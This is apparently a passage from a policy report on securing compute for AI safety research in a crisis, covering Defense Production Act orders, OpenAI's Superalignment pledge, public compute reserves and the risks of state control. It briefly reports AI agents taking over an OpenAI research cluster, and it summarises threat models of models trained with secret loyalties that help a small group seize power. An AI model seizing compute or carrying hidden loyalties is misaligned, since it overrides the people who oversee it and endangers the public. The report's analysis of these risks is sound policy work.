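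The condition would have to bind everyone with a claim on the chips. If only the building's operator signed the lease, Oracle could say it had promised nothing, and OpenAI could say the same about its models. The government would also have to include the condition from the start, because it would lose most of its bargaining power once the data center was running. A company that disliked the terms could still build on private land.

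### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured so far to its new Superalignment team over the next four years. The team was supposed to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

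Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI then disbanded it. In August, chief executive Sam Altman said the company was still committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work, but across the whole company instead of to one team. This broader commitment is much easier to meet because OpenAI could count work it would do anyway, such as testing products before release.

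The original promise was also ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 H100-equivalents by July 2023. If the promise meant 20% of those chips for the full four years, the team would have received about 700 million chip-hours. If it meant spreading the 20% over four years, so that the team had 5% of the chips at any time, the total would have been 175 million. That is only slightly more than the 167 million the 90-day order would deliver on the timetable estimated earlier.

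On either reading, the pledge was bound to shrink as a share of OpenAI's compute, because it covered only compute the company had secured by 2023. On the same assumption, 20,000 chips would have been just over 1% of the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A more useful pledge would cover a share of current compute, define safety work and let an outside auditor check the records every quarter.

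### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't include a compute pledge. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments:

- internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
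- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the board to oversee the process.

None of them reserves chips for safety research or gives the government a claim on chips in an emergency. The accord is also voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor.

But the companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use these meetings to discuss a compute pool. They would have an antitrust defense for what they agreed there only if the government first initiated a voluntary agreement and followed the section 708 procedure.

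### When keeping a promise becomes expensive

Companies may abandon their commitments just when their chips are most valuable. OpenAI's promise of compute for its safety team supports this worry, because the team was competing with popular products for chips and could not hold the company to its promise.

The airlines have a better record. They supplied aircraft in all three activations, including the Gulf War, when they carried most of the troops who traveled by air. But they had binding contracts and got paid. The Pentagon has also never activated Stage III, so nobody knows how the airlines would respond to the most expensive call-up. The 2021 activation wasn't a hard test, since it took only 4% of the fleet while the pandemic was keeping many travelers at home.

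These cases suggest that a call-up contract would be more reliable with a cloud provider than with a developer. A provider that earns $2 per chip-hour from the government loses little if its other customers would have paid about the same. A developer could lose its lead over a rival, and that lead might be worth far more than the rent or any reasonable penalty for breaking the contract. The government could reduce this problem by calling on several developers at once, so that no single company fell behind.

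Commerce could also use a rated order as a backup if a company broke its contract. Paid drills would help, because a company that had recently sold the government computing time or access to an unreleased model could no longer easily claim that it didn't supply such things. A cautious developer might refuse to sign for that reason. If Title I had lapsed, the government would have to sue for breach of contract, which could easily take longer than the 90 days it needed the chips for.

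## Standing public compute reserves

A public compute reserve is computing capacity that a government owns or controls in advance and can assign to safety work in a crisis. Officials could use it to start the first experiments while lawyers were still preparing orders to companies, and if it held enough chips, the government wouldn't have to sue for more. The United States designed a general-purpose reserve in 2021 but hasn't put it into operation. Existing large public machines mostly serve academic science and nuclear weapons research.

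### The 2021 blueprint

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed making the pandemic's volunteer computing consortium permanent. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, thought the consortium had succeeded, but that its improvised procedures had added heavily to staff workloads and that diverting machines to COVID-19 had delayed other research. The consortium had also been limited to work that researchers could publish, which the council considered inadequate for emergencies involving cybersecurity or critical infrastructure.

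The reserve would mostly be a network of existing machines. Government laboratories, universities and companies would sign agreements in advance, much as airlines do for the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. A program office would write the criteria for activating the reserve, review research proposals and hold at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would approve activation and the rules for dividing up computing time.

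The council estimated three costs:

- $2 million a year for the program office;
- $2 million a year for software to connect the machines;
- 20% on top of what an agency already spends on computing resources.

The extra 20% would be by far the largest cost. Agencies would use the extra capacity for their normal work, but in return they would have to hand over a much larger share of their machines in an emergency. If federal agencies were already going to buy about 167,000 AI chips, another 20% would bring the total to 200,000. Half of those would provide the 100,000 chips in the running example.

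Under the blueprint, applicants would have to plan to release their data and code to the public. This rule would be a poor fit for AI safety, because a team working from a developer's confidential incident logs couldn't promise to do so.

The government later set up a pilot program office and held a discussion exercise in August 2024. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes how 20 experts, mostly from government agencies, worked through scenarios of a gas spill in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. The experts didn't agree on whether the reserve should support research or help run the emergency response. But they concluded that agencies' lack of legal authority to take part would be a major obstacle, and that the government should fix this before a crisis.

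At that point the reserve was "not yet an operational entity", and it doesn't seem to have become one since. NITRD, the federal computing research program that hosts the pilot office, lists no activity after a workshop in March 2025. The office's members include the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health, but not Homeland Security or Commerce, the two departments most likely to run an emergency AI program under the DPA.

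### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the closest thing the United States has to a public AI cloud. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has led it since it began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives American researchers and educators free computing time on government and company machines. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it has served about 900 research teams and educators. NAIRR's goals include making AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy, and AI safety was among the subjects of its first 35 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024).

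However, NAIRR is tiny compared with an order for 100,000 chips. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) listed 1,360 H100-class chips on five machines that September. Using them only for safety research for 90 days would provide 2.9 million chip-hours, or 1.4% of the 216 million in the running example. The largest machine has 608 of these chips, so none of the five could run the 1,000-chip experiment described earlier.

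Counting older and slower chips gives a higher figure. *The NAIRR Pilot*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, put the initial pilot at the equivalent of roughly 5,000 H100s. But most of the machines weren't available all year, and many were already nearly full with other research. CSET estimated that AI projects could use about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total, or about 1.2 million H100 chip-hours. The reserved chips in the running example would do that much work in 12 hours.

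Companies have added to this. Voltage Park, a cloud provider and NSF partner, gave a million H100 chip-hours, equal to another ten hours of the running example. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run NAIRR permanently. But the award pays for operations and coordination, not infrastructure purchases, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

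Researchers apply to the NAIRR Pilot with a proposal of up to three pages, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. This process would be quick enough for an emergency if reviewers were ready. NAIRR's administrators would also need the right to interrupt projects they had already approved, and the universities and companies that supply the machines would have to agree to that.

### Larger public machines

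The Energy Department's national laboratories have far more computing power than NAIRR. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore in California, has 44,544 AMD chips, each about as fast as an H100 for AI work. It is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so it already has the physical security needed for a dangerous model, but the weapons program would have to give up time on it.

In October 2025, the department announced plans for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It would have as many chips as the running example and more computing power. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in the project, and the department's partnership model lets companies that invest in a machine also use it. To use all of Solstice in an emergency, the government would therefore need to write that right into the agreement.

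These machines are also part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The mission connects the laboratories' computers, data and models, and the Energy Department has signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to cooperate on it. The connections would be useful in an AI emergency, but the mission's purpose is science and energy, not AI safety.

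Projects that win a yearly competition get most of the computing time on the department's open-science supercomputers. Laboratory directors assign a smaller share at their own discretion, and they could probably move some of it to safety research within days.

California's 2025 AI law, SB 53, requires a group of experts to design a public cloud called CalCompute that would support safe and ethical AI, and to report by January 1, 2027. Even this planning depends on the legislature funding it, so CalCompute can't help in an emergency any time soon.

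Britain comes closer to having a reserve for safety work. Its own AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. When the government announced Isambard-AI in 2023, it promised priority access for what is now the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The institute has staff who can use the machine, and it already works with the models' developers. The government plans to expand the whole resource at least twentyfold by 2030.

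By October 2025, the European Union had selected 19 "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with technical help, mainly for European startups, small companies and researchers. Their largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The EU also wants several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. These would be about the size of the running example, but companies would own part of them and expect to earn money from them.

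The table shows what each system could supply if it ran only safety research for 90 days. Every system except Solstice uses chips that are each roughly as fast as an H100.

| System | Chips | Chip-hours in 90 days | Share of 216 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, five machines | 1,360 | 2.9 million | 1.4% |
| Venado, at Los Alamos | 2,560 | 5.5 million | 2.6% |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 11.8 million | 5.4% |
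| JUPITER, EU | 24,000 | 52 million | 24% |
| El Capitan, US | 44,544 | 96 million | 45% |
| Solstice, US (planned) | 100,000 | 216 million | 100% |
| CalCompute, California (planned) | Not decided | None yet | None yet |

### Buying chips with DPA money

If Congress didn't fund a reserve directly, the president might be able to start one under Title III of the DPA. Title III lets the government spend money to build up industries that national defense depends on, whereas Title I lets it have its orders filled first. Under Title III, the government can guarantee loans (section 301), make loans (section 302), and make purchases, commit to purchases or provide subsidies (section 303).

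*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes using section 303 of the Act to buy AI chips for a government cloud, and Title I to move the government's order ahead of other buyers'. Dodge mainly wants to give researchers an alternative to the few companies that dominate cloud computing, but a government could use the same method to buy chips for safety work.

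Before using section 303, the president must normally determine in writing that:

- the product is essential to the national defense;
- industry won't supply enough of it in time without help;
- Title III is the most cost-effective and practical way to meet the need.

Spending more than $50 million on one shortage also requires an act of Congress. At Dodge's upper figure of $30,000 per H100, $50 million buys only about 1,700 chips. However, presidents can waive these requirements during a national emergency, or by determining that a shortage would severely impair national defense, and they have often done so.

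Dodge makes a good case that AI chips are important enough to qualify. It is less clear that buying them serves Title III's purpose of creating or protecting American industrial capability. A company could object that the government would just be another buyer of chips made in Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law limits Title III's incentives to domestic sources. Nvidia is American, but the location of its factories could invite a challenge. The government could answer that the public cloud itself is the domestic capability. It would be safer to use Title III to support a new American data center and take some of its computing time in return.

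A president can easily waive Title III's restrictions, as its recent use for energy shows. On April 20, 2026, President Trump issued five determinations covering coal, oil, gas, the power grid and other large energy projects. According to Mondaq, each waived the usual findings, notices and waiting periods, but none provided new money.

The money came from $1 billion that Congress had set aside for the DPA in July 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that Congress wrote no further direction into the law. By late October, the Energy Department had announced as much as $592 million in funding: up to $425 million for 13 coal plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal, $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline. Some of these announcements helped Republicans in close races. The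 department had also promised an unspecified amount to a Texas oil refinery.

If the remaining $408 million were still available, it would buy about 13,600 H100s at $30,000 each, not including servers or buildings. Chips for the full reserve of 100,000 would cost $3 billion. That is four times the $750 million that the DPA Fund can carry over from one year to the next, although the limit doesn't apply to new appropriations. It is also about a tenth of the $30.4 billion in DPA funding that the Pentagon has requested for fiscal year 2027.

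The DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) would make large planned purchases easier and emergency purchases harder. It would raise the fund's limit to $2 billion and require only notice to the responsible committees, instead of an act of Congress, for activities above $100 million. But it would abolish the president's power to waive the findings, so officials would have to justify even an emergency purchase before signing a contract.

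Congress has little time to decide any of this in 2026. According to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), the House had passed only three of the 12 annual spending bills by late October, and current government funding ends on December 11.

### Idle machines or interruptible research

Lehane's model for a compute reserve is the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Stored oil keeps for decades, but an idle chip loses value every month and its unused hours can't be recovered. A reserve of idle machines would also have no regular users to notice a slow network or outdated software.

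It makes more sense to run research on the machines that officials can interrupt. Users would get free or cheap time, but their jobs might be stopped at an hour's notice. Those training models already save checkpoints, so they would lose little work. All users would still lose access for the 90 days, which could be serious for a doctoral student or a hospital, so the reserve could exempt some machines from the emergency plan for work that can't wait.

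Safety research would be the best everyday use, because staff would already have the models, tests and monitoring in place when an emergency began. A fully used reserve of 100,000 chips would provide 876 million chip-hours a year, about four times the running example, and some of that research might prevent an emergency. But if the chips already do safety research, redirecting them in an emergency only changes which safety problem they work on, whereas interrupting climate models would increase the total computing time spent on safety. As a compromise, a government could give safety researchers half of the everyday time.

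### Keeping up with the frontier

A reserve also shrinks relative to private clusters. If the largest cluster doubles in size every seven months, as Epoch AI estimates, a reserve that matched it at first would have the following share of its computing power after m months:

2^(−m/7)

After 21 months, the share would be an eighth. After five years, a common working life for a data center chip, it would be less than 1%. This trend may not last, since power and money could run short, but buying 100,000 chips once and keeping them for a decade would be a mistake. The government could instead replace a fifth of the machines each year, which would cost about the same on average and keep some of them modern.

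Older chips would still be useful for short experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, but long experiments on the largest models would need the newest machines.

### Getting frontier models onto public machines

Without an agreement with a developer, a public reserve could run only open models. Developers can evidently agree to supply a model to a national laboratory, since government researchers have used OpenAI's o3 on Venado. But a copy supplied before an emergency would also become outdated, and it almost certainly wouldn't be the unreleased model that caused the emergency.

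A standing agreement could require the developer to supply a current model within, say, 48 hours. The developer would have to trust the laboratory's security and decide in advance which government staff could access the weights. It would probably trust a national laboratory that handles nuclear secrets more readily than a university computing center.

For less sensitive work, researchers don't need the weights. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists credits for using companies' AI models among NAIRR's resources. The reserve could run the experiments while the agents directing them ran on the developer's machines. This would protect the weights, but the developer could cut off the agents, and outsiders couldn't examine the model's internals.

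### Who gets the time

Officials need to decide who can assign the reserve before anyone competes for it. Under the 2021 blueprint, its program office would judge proposals, but for AI emergencies the judges would need to understand frontier models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be a natural choice because it tests these models.

Under the blueprint, applicants would have to describe their readiness, their work's likely effect on the crisis and the computing resources they need. Reviewers for a safety reserve could also ask which dangerous behavior the work would reduce and how to measure the reduction, and they could apply the tests for capability gains described earlier. Proposals for the first week of a crisis, such as reproducing the incident on a contained model, could be approved years in advance.

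Keeping the reserve for safety work is the harder problem. Congress has ordered sales from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve to pay for unrelated spending, and presidents have used it to lower gasoline prices. A reserve of 100,000 chips running interruptible jobs would look available to any agency with an urgent project. Military planners might have a good case for using it in a war, and so might the Genesis Mission for meeting a scientific deadline.

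A law creating the reserve could limit interruptions to listed emergencies, end each interruption after 90 days unless Congress extended it, and require a public record of how many chip-hours went to each purpose. Inspectors could check the reserve's use more easily than a company's use of its own chips, because the government would hold the logs. The list might leave out an emergency that later happened, so the law would need to let the oversight body approve interruptions for unlisted emergencies.

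### What a reserve would cost

The estimate below is for 100,000 H100s that last five years. The chip price comes from Dodge. *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi 2026) gives the price that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, pays to secure generating capacity. The other figures are assumptions, including a power demand of 140 megawatts, twice what the chips alone would use.

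| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 × $30,000 ÷ 5 years | $600 million |
| Servers, network and building | Half as much again | $300 million |
| Electricity | 140 megawatts at $70 per megawatt-hour | $86 million |
| Generating capacity | 140 megawatts at $333.44 per megawatt-day | $17 million |
| Staff, repairs and security | Assumed | $100 million |
| Total | | About $1.1 billion |

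If every chip ran all year, this would come to $1.26 per chip-hour. At 70% use it would be $1.80, only slightly below the $2 rental price assumed earlier. So the government wouldn't save much by owning the chips even if it kept them fairly busy, and would lose heavily if they sat idle. The $1.1 billion would pay for two and a half 90-day orders every year.

The blueprint's approach is cheaper because agencies pay only for the additional sixth of the 200,000 chips. Those 33,000 chips would cost about $370 million a year, plus $4 million for the office and software. This low cost depends on agencies wanting the other 167,000 chips for their own work. Except for Solstice, nothing in the table above suggests agencies will have those chips soon.

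Electricity might also be harder to obtain than money. In two of his April determinations, Trump declared new energy infrastructure essential to national defense. Less than three months later, New York's governor paused new very large data centers for a year, as Sofi describes. She wanted to keep residents from paying for power lines that data centers might never fully use. A federal compute reserve would face the same objection from local customers, though placing it at a national laboratory that already has a large power supply would help.

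### A reserve compared with an emergency order

| | Public reserve | Order for private chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours, if staff have sealed and tested the site | Day 4 for the first 10,000 chips, day 29 for all 100,000 |
| Scale | Limited to what the government has bought | Potentially any large American cluster |
| Cost | About $1.1 billion a year for 100,000 chips, or $370 million if shared | $432 million for each 90 days, and little in other years |
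| Legal risk | Low, if agencies have authority in advance | Likely lawsuits, and Title I could lapse |
| Access to the best models | Only by agreement | Good for released models, uncertain for unreleased ones |
| Risk of abuse | Officials could divert it without a company's cooperation | Companies and courts could resist |

The reserve's main advantages are speed and legal safety. No company would lose its property, and the reserve would still be available if Title I had expired. But an agency can't use its own machines for whatever it likes, because federal law restricts appropriated money to the purposes Congress approved. The Energy Department might need another agency to pay for safety research on a machine that Congress funded for nuclear weapons. Cohen and Patel found obstacles of this kind, and the government could remove this one with a sentence in a spending bill.

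An emergency order can supply far more chips than a reserve can, and newer ones. It can also take chips away from a dangerous training run, which a reserve can't do. If a government relied only on a reserve, the developer would continue training while the government's researchers worked on a fix.

A reserve can supply compute while an order is still taking effect. On the timetable estimated earlier, an order for 100,000 chips would deliver just under a million chip-hours in its first week because companies would still be clearing and securing the site. A sealed reserve of 10,000 chips would deliver 1.7 million in the same week. But a reserve might weaken the legal case for the order, since Commerce would have to explain why the government's own chips weren't enough.

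### Whether public systems are too small to matter

The present figures give reasonable grounds for dismissing public compute. Even the higher estimate for NAIRR, 5,000 H100s, is about 0.025% of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Anthropic's safety research probably uses several times as much compute as NAIRR has. If a failure appears only in the largest models after days of work, researchers on a 608-chip machine may never see it. The money for a small reserve might do more good if spent on a retainer for private chips.

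But many useful experiments are small. NAIRR's 1,360 newer chips could do all the training in Chen and colleagues' study in about 35 minutes. A modest public system could also check a developer's claim to have fixed its model, and checking a finished method takes much less compute than finding it. Independent checks on machines the developer doesn't control are valuable because the developer has a strong interest in reopening for business.

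This reply works for failures that researchers can reproduce in small models, and for those in larger models if the developer provides access, but not for long experiments on a frontier model, which would still need private chips. A reserve of about 10,000 well-connected chips therefore looks like better value than one of 100,000. The smaller reserve would cost around $110 million a year and could run several 1,000-chip experiments at once. Its trained staff would already know how to use a larger cluster when the government obtained one through an order or a call-up contract.

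## Risks of state control and the safeguards proposed

A government that can direct 100,000 chips, a frontier model and a trained staff toward safety work can also use them for other purposes. It might keep them after the emergency ends, or use them to help whoever is in office. The evidence for these dangers is uneven. American presidents have prolonged emergencies and spent emergency money where it helped them politically, but nobody has yet used AI to take over a country.

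### How power could concentrate

Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, points out that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that a government loses their support if it harms their communities too badly. It warns that automating their work would weaken both checks.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which advanced AI could let a small group seize a country:

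- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- Somebody could secretly train a model to be loyal to one person, and that model could pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to build.
- A few people could keep the best systems for hacking, weapons design or political strategy to themselves.

An emergency research order could start this process without anyone intending it. The government gets access to a model and the chips to run it. AI agents then do work that would once have taken hundreds of researchers, any of whom could have resigned or talked to a journalist. Officials restrict access for security reasons, so only a few people can see how the program trains its models. If the armed forces later adopt one of those models, any loyalty hidden in it would remain when they use it.

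Safety research adds to the danger because it requires unusual access, which anyone trying to insert a secret loyalty into a model would also need. Researchers may need a model without its safeguards, and they need to be able to change its behavior through training. Davidson and colleagues also expect less scrutiny in a crisis and note that a person who seizes power may begin with modest aims or sincerely believe they are preventing a catastrophe.

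They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a system as capable and efficient as a human brain, using about 100 million H100-equivalents. A government order for 100,000 H100s would provide a thousandth of that computing power, enough for 1,000 to 10 million copies. That ranges from the size of a large research laboratory to more than the federal civilian workforce. The range is wide because scientists disagree about how much computation a brain does. The coup scenarios depend on AI far more capable than anything that existed when the paper came out in April 2025.

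The best reply to concerns about state control is that one 90-day order would leave most power over AI with those who already hold it, because it would take a tiny share of the world's AI compute and other developers would keep their own models. Davidson and colleagues worry much more about a single centralized project, because no outsider would have AI good enough to check its models for secret loyalties. They would centralize only if that were necessary to reduce other risks, though they accept that it could reduce racing between developers and improve security. An order is therefore safer if each developer runs its own model and shares the results than if officials collect every developer's weights in one building.

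Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the scope of her paper on a centralized project. But she wants the project to have a plan in case insiders attempt a power grab, and she thinks stopping them might require an emergency shutdown or even military intervention.

### From safety to weapons and surveillance

Suppose a war begins on day 40 of the safety program and the military wants to break into enemy networks. The program already has agents that have spent weeks attacking a sealed data center to find its flaws, and officials could redirect them in an afternoon. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that rules can't easily separate offensive use from safety work, because people have to find vulnerabilities to fix them.

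A government could also repurpose monitoring tools for surveillance. Software that scans millions of agent transcripts for misconduct might need only modest changes to read citizens' messages. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that a state with advanced AI might predict and suppress protests before they put real pressure on the government. The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic to drop its limit on mass surveillance shows that officials may object to such restrictions.

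The DPA is now used far beyond its original purpose. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilization into a general tool of economic intervention by stretching the meaning of national defense. He writes for a libertarian research group that dislikes such intervention, but the record supports him. According to the Congressional Research Service, presidents have used the Act since 2020 for pandemic supplies, clean energy, minerals and fossil fuels. Congress helped by widening the definition of national defense, and it has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020.

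The Pentagon can already place rated orders for its own computing time, so it doesn't need a safety program to get chips. But the program would give it access to unreleased models without their safeguards, and to people who know how to use them. Restrictions on changing the program's purpose should therefore be even stricter for the models than for the chips.

### Favored companies and districts

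When a law gives officials money or power without rules for choosing recipients, they can choose those who help them politically. Congress set no such rules for the $1 billion it gave the DPA in 2025, and Roll Call connects some of the spending to close races. Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican in a race that forecasters rated a toss-up, joined the energy secretary to announce the funding for a gas pipeline. Representative John McGuire, another Republican with a potentially vulnerable seat, attended the announcement about power lines. Vice President JD Vance promised the refinery support while campaigning in Tyler, Texas, for the Republican Senate candidate.

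The timing looks bad but doesn't prove that the projects lacked merit. The pipeline and power lines account for $92 million of the roughly $592 million announced by then, or about 16%. Most of the rest was for coal plants in various states, and Roll Call doesn't connect those to particular races.

The government added to the spending on October 22, when President Trump determined that petroleum production was essential to national defense. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* noted that high fuel prices threatened his party in the November 3 elections. Experts quoted in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* doubted that the accompanying $150 million would lower prices, partly because refineries had no spare capacity. The determination also waived requirements in section 303 of the Act, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination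 Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). Waiving the required findings makes favoritism harder to detect because nobody has to record why a project deserves the money.

Under a compute order, officials would choose which company loses its chips, whose model does the research and who receives the $432 million. A president could take a critic's training cluster and leave a donor's alone. This might be popular. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and produces a podcast about AI, predicts that after a severe incident the public may want the government to interfere with AI companies for its own sake. The targeted company could sue because Commerce has a duty to spread allocation orders equitably, but it might lose months of training before it won.

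### Emergencies that outlast their cause

An emergency can last long after the original danger because the president who gains power from it also decides whether to continue it. Some American examples are much longer than the 90 days in the running example:

| National emergency | Declared | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | November 1979 | More than 45 years, and still in force in 2025 |
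| Southern border | February 2019 | 23 months |
| COVID-19 | March 2020 | 37 months |
| Energy | January 2025 | At least 21 months |

Trump cited the energy emergency again in his October 2026 petroleum memorandum (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act To Increase Petroleum Production*). Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did twice in 2019 to keep the border emergency going.

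These four cases aren't a representative sample. Many of the longest emergencies, including the one about Iran, exist to keep sanctions in place, so their length is weak evidence of how long an AI emergency would last. A rated order or set-aside also doesn't require a declared emergency, and the draft order for 100,000 chips has its own end date. The more likely problem is that Commerce would keep issuing new orders.

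If the program ran for as long as the COVID-19 emergency lasted, it would use 2.7 billion chip-hours and cost $5.4 billion. The cost provides some protection, since Congress would have to keep funding it. That protection would be weaker if officials used allocation orders and left the companies to sue for compensation.

### How companies and rivals might react

A company that expects to lose chips after reporting an accident has a reason not to report it. Suppose reporting would lead to an order that costs a developer $500 million in delays, and a concealed accident has a one-in-five chance of coming to light and bringing the same order anyway. To make honesty the cheaper choice, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed

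$500 million × (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2 = $2 billion

The Defense Production Act's maximum fine for disobeying an order is $10,000, which would be far too small for this purpose. A company could also avoid having anything to report by running fewer tests.

Companies may withhold information even when they don't risk losing chips. 80,000 Hours complains that the public still doesn't have the full story of how a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster. The government could give companies less reason to conceal information by taking chips from several providers and sparing any company that reports promptly, unless that company's own training run is the source of the danger.

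Moving compute abroad would be a slower response. A company can't quickly relocate a data center, but it can build the next one in a country where Commerce's rated orders don't apply. Power, land and export rules probably matter more to that choice than the small chance of a paid 90-day order. Repeated or unpaid orders could give companies a stronger reason to build abroad.

If the United States gathered chips and automated researchers under a defense law, a rival such as China might doubt that the purpose was safety and speed up its own program. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that several Manhattan Project scientists came to think that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven them to build the bomb less cautiously. She wants the officials who track rivals' progress to be separate from those building the AI, so that they have no reason to exaggerate. She also recommends that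 if the United States pauses for safety reasons, it tell China, ideally with evidence that China can verify. An order that visibly stopped a training run would reassure China more than one that only added chips to a secret project.

### Arguments over nationalization

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes, on free-market grounds, both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" nationalization, in which it takes shares in them or part of their profits. He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that under government control officials would choose the firms, technical solutions and uses of AI instead. He thinks this would damage innovation, free speech and national competitiveness, and that broad-based taxes or generally applicable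 regulations could address the problems of AI with less harm.

Thierer's point about technical solutions applies to a safety program. Officials choosing among alignment methods could make the same mistake as the governments that expected chemical synthesis to be the best way to make penicillin. But competition may supply too little safety research, because a developer bears only part of the harm when its model attacks a hospital. A temporary order that funded several rival approaches would partly meet his objection, though he would probably still prefer that the government not choose at all.

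Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that AI is a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy owners, and that the public should take it from them without paying. He considers this a question of sovereignty. He cites a bill drafted by Anthropic as an example of companies setting their own limits. By his account, regulators would block a model under the bill only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

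Ackerman wants the government to use the Defense Production Act, but the Act's requisition power has lapsed, and the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking the companies without paying for them. His complaint about accountability is more persuasive, since nobody outside Anthropic elected the people who decide how much risk its models may pose.

Senator Bernie Sanders has called AI a national emergency that "demands immediate and bold action from Congress", according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. He is seeking legislation rather than a presidential declaration. His bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, suspend advanced development until regulators had set safety requirements, and permanently ban superintelligence. Executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades. He plans to reintroduce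 the bill in January 2027. The suspension would free a lot of compute, but wouldn't by itself assign any of it to safety research. TechRadar raises the usual objection that companies in other countries could continue development.

Sanders has also proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. Thierer cites reports that senior Trump administration officials have had preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about federal shareholdings or profit sharing. Such a stake could distort a later compute order, because a government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money by taking its chips and could make money by taking a competitor's.

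Private control could produce the same concentration of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that, in the extreme, one country, company or person could end up with nearly all the power in the world. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually uses it to gain power. Davidson and colleagues think AI project leaders are the people most likely to build secret loyalties into models, because they control how the models are trained.

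A government answers to voters and courts in ways that a company doesn't, although secrecy can weaken both checks. But a government also has police and an army, and a head of state already commands them, whereas a chief executive would have to get a compromised model into the armed forces or hack their systems. It therefore seems safer for officials and developers each to control something the other needs than for either to control everything. Redirection can preserve that balance better than nationalization if the developer keeps the weights and the government can inspect how they are used.

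### Limits on when an order can start and how long it can last

The Cato Institute proposes that states restrict emergency powers before an AI crisis begins. It points out that during COVID-19, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and that in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had already used the powers. Its proposals for AI include these:

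- A governor would need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's unchecked internal warning wouldn't be enough.
- A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence, and the law would list the powers available for AI incidents. It would leave out the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property.

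An objective trigger would make it harder to invent an emergency as an excuse for taking chips. It would also delay action when the main evidence is inside a company, so the independent body would need a right to see that evidence within hours. The list of permitted powers would prevent misuse by denying governors any power to redirect private chips, so the federal government would have to act from the first day.

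A legislative vote at 14 days would limit how long one official could act alone, but legislators would have little research to judge. On the timetable estimated earlier, the program would have used only 6 million of its 216 million chip-hours by then. Legislators could still ask whether the emergency was real and whether the money had gone to the right companies. The Texas legislature normally meets only every other year, so outside its regular session the governor would have to call a special one.

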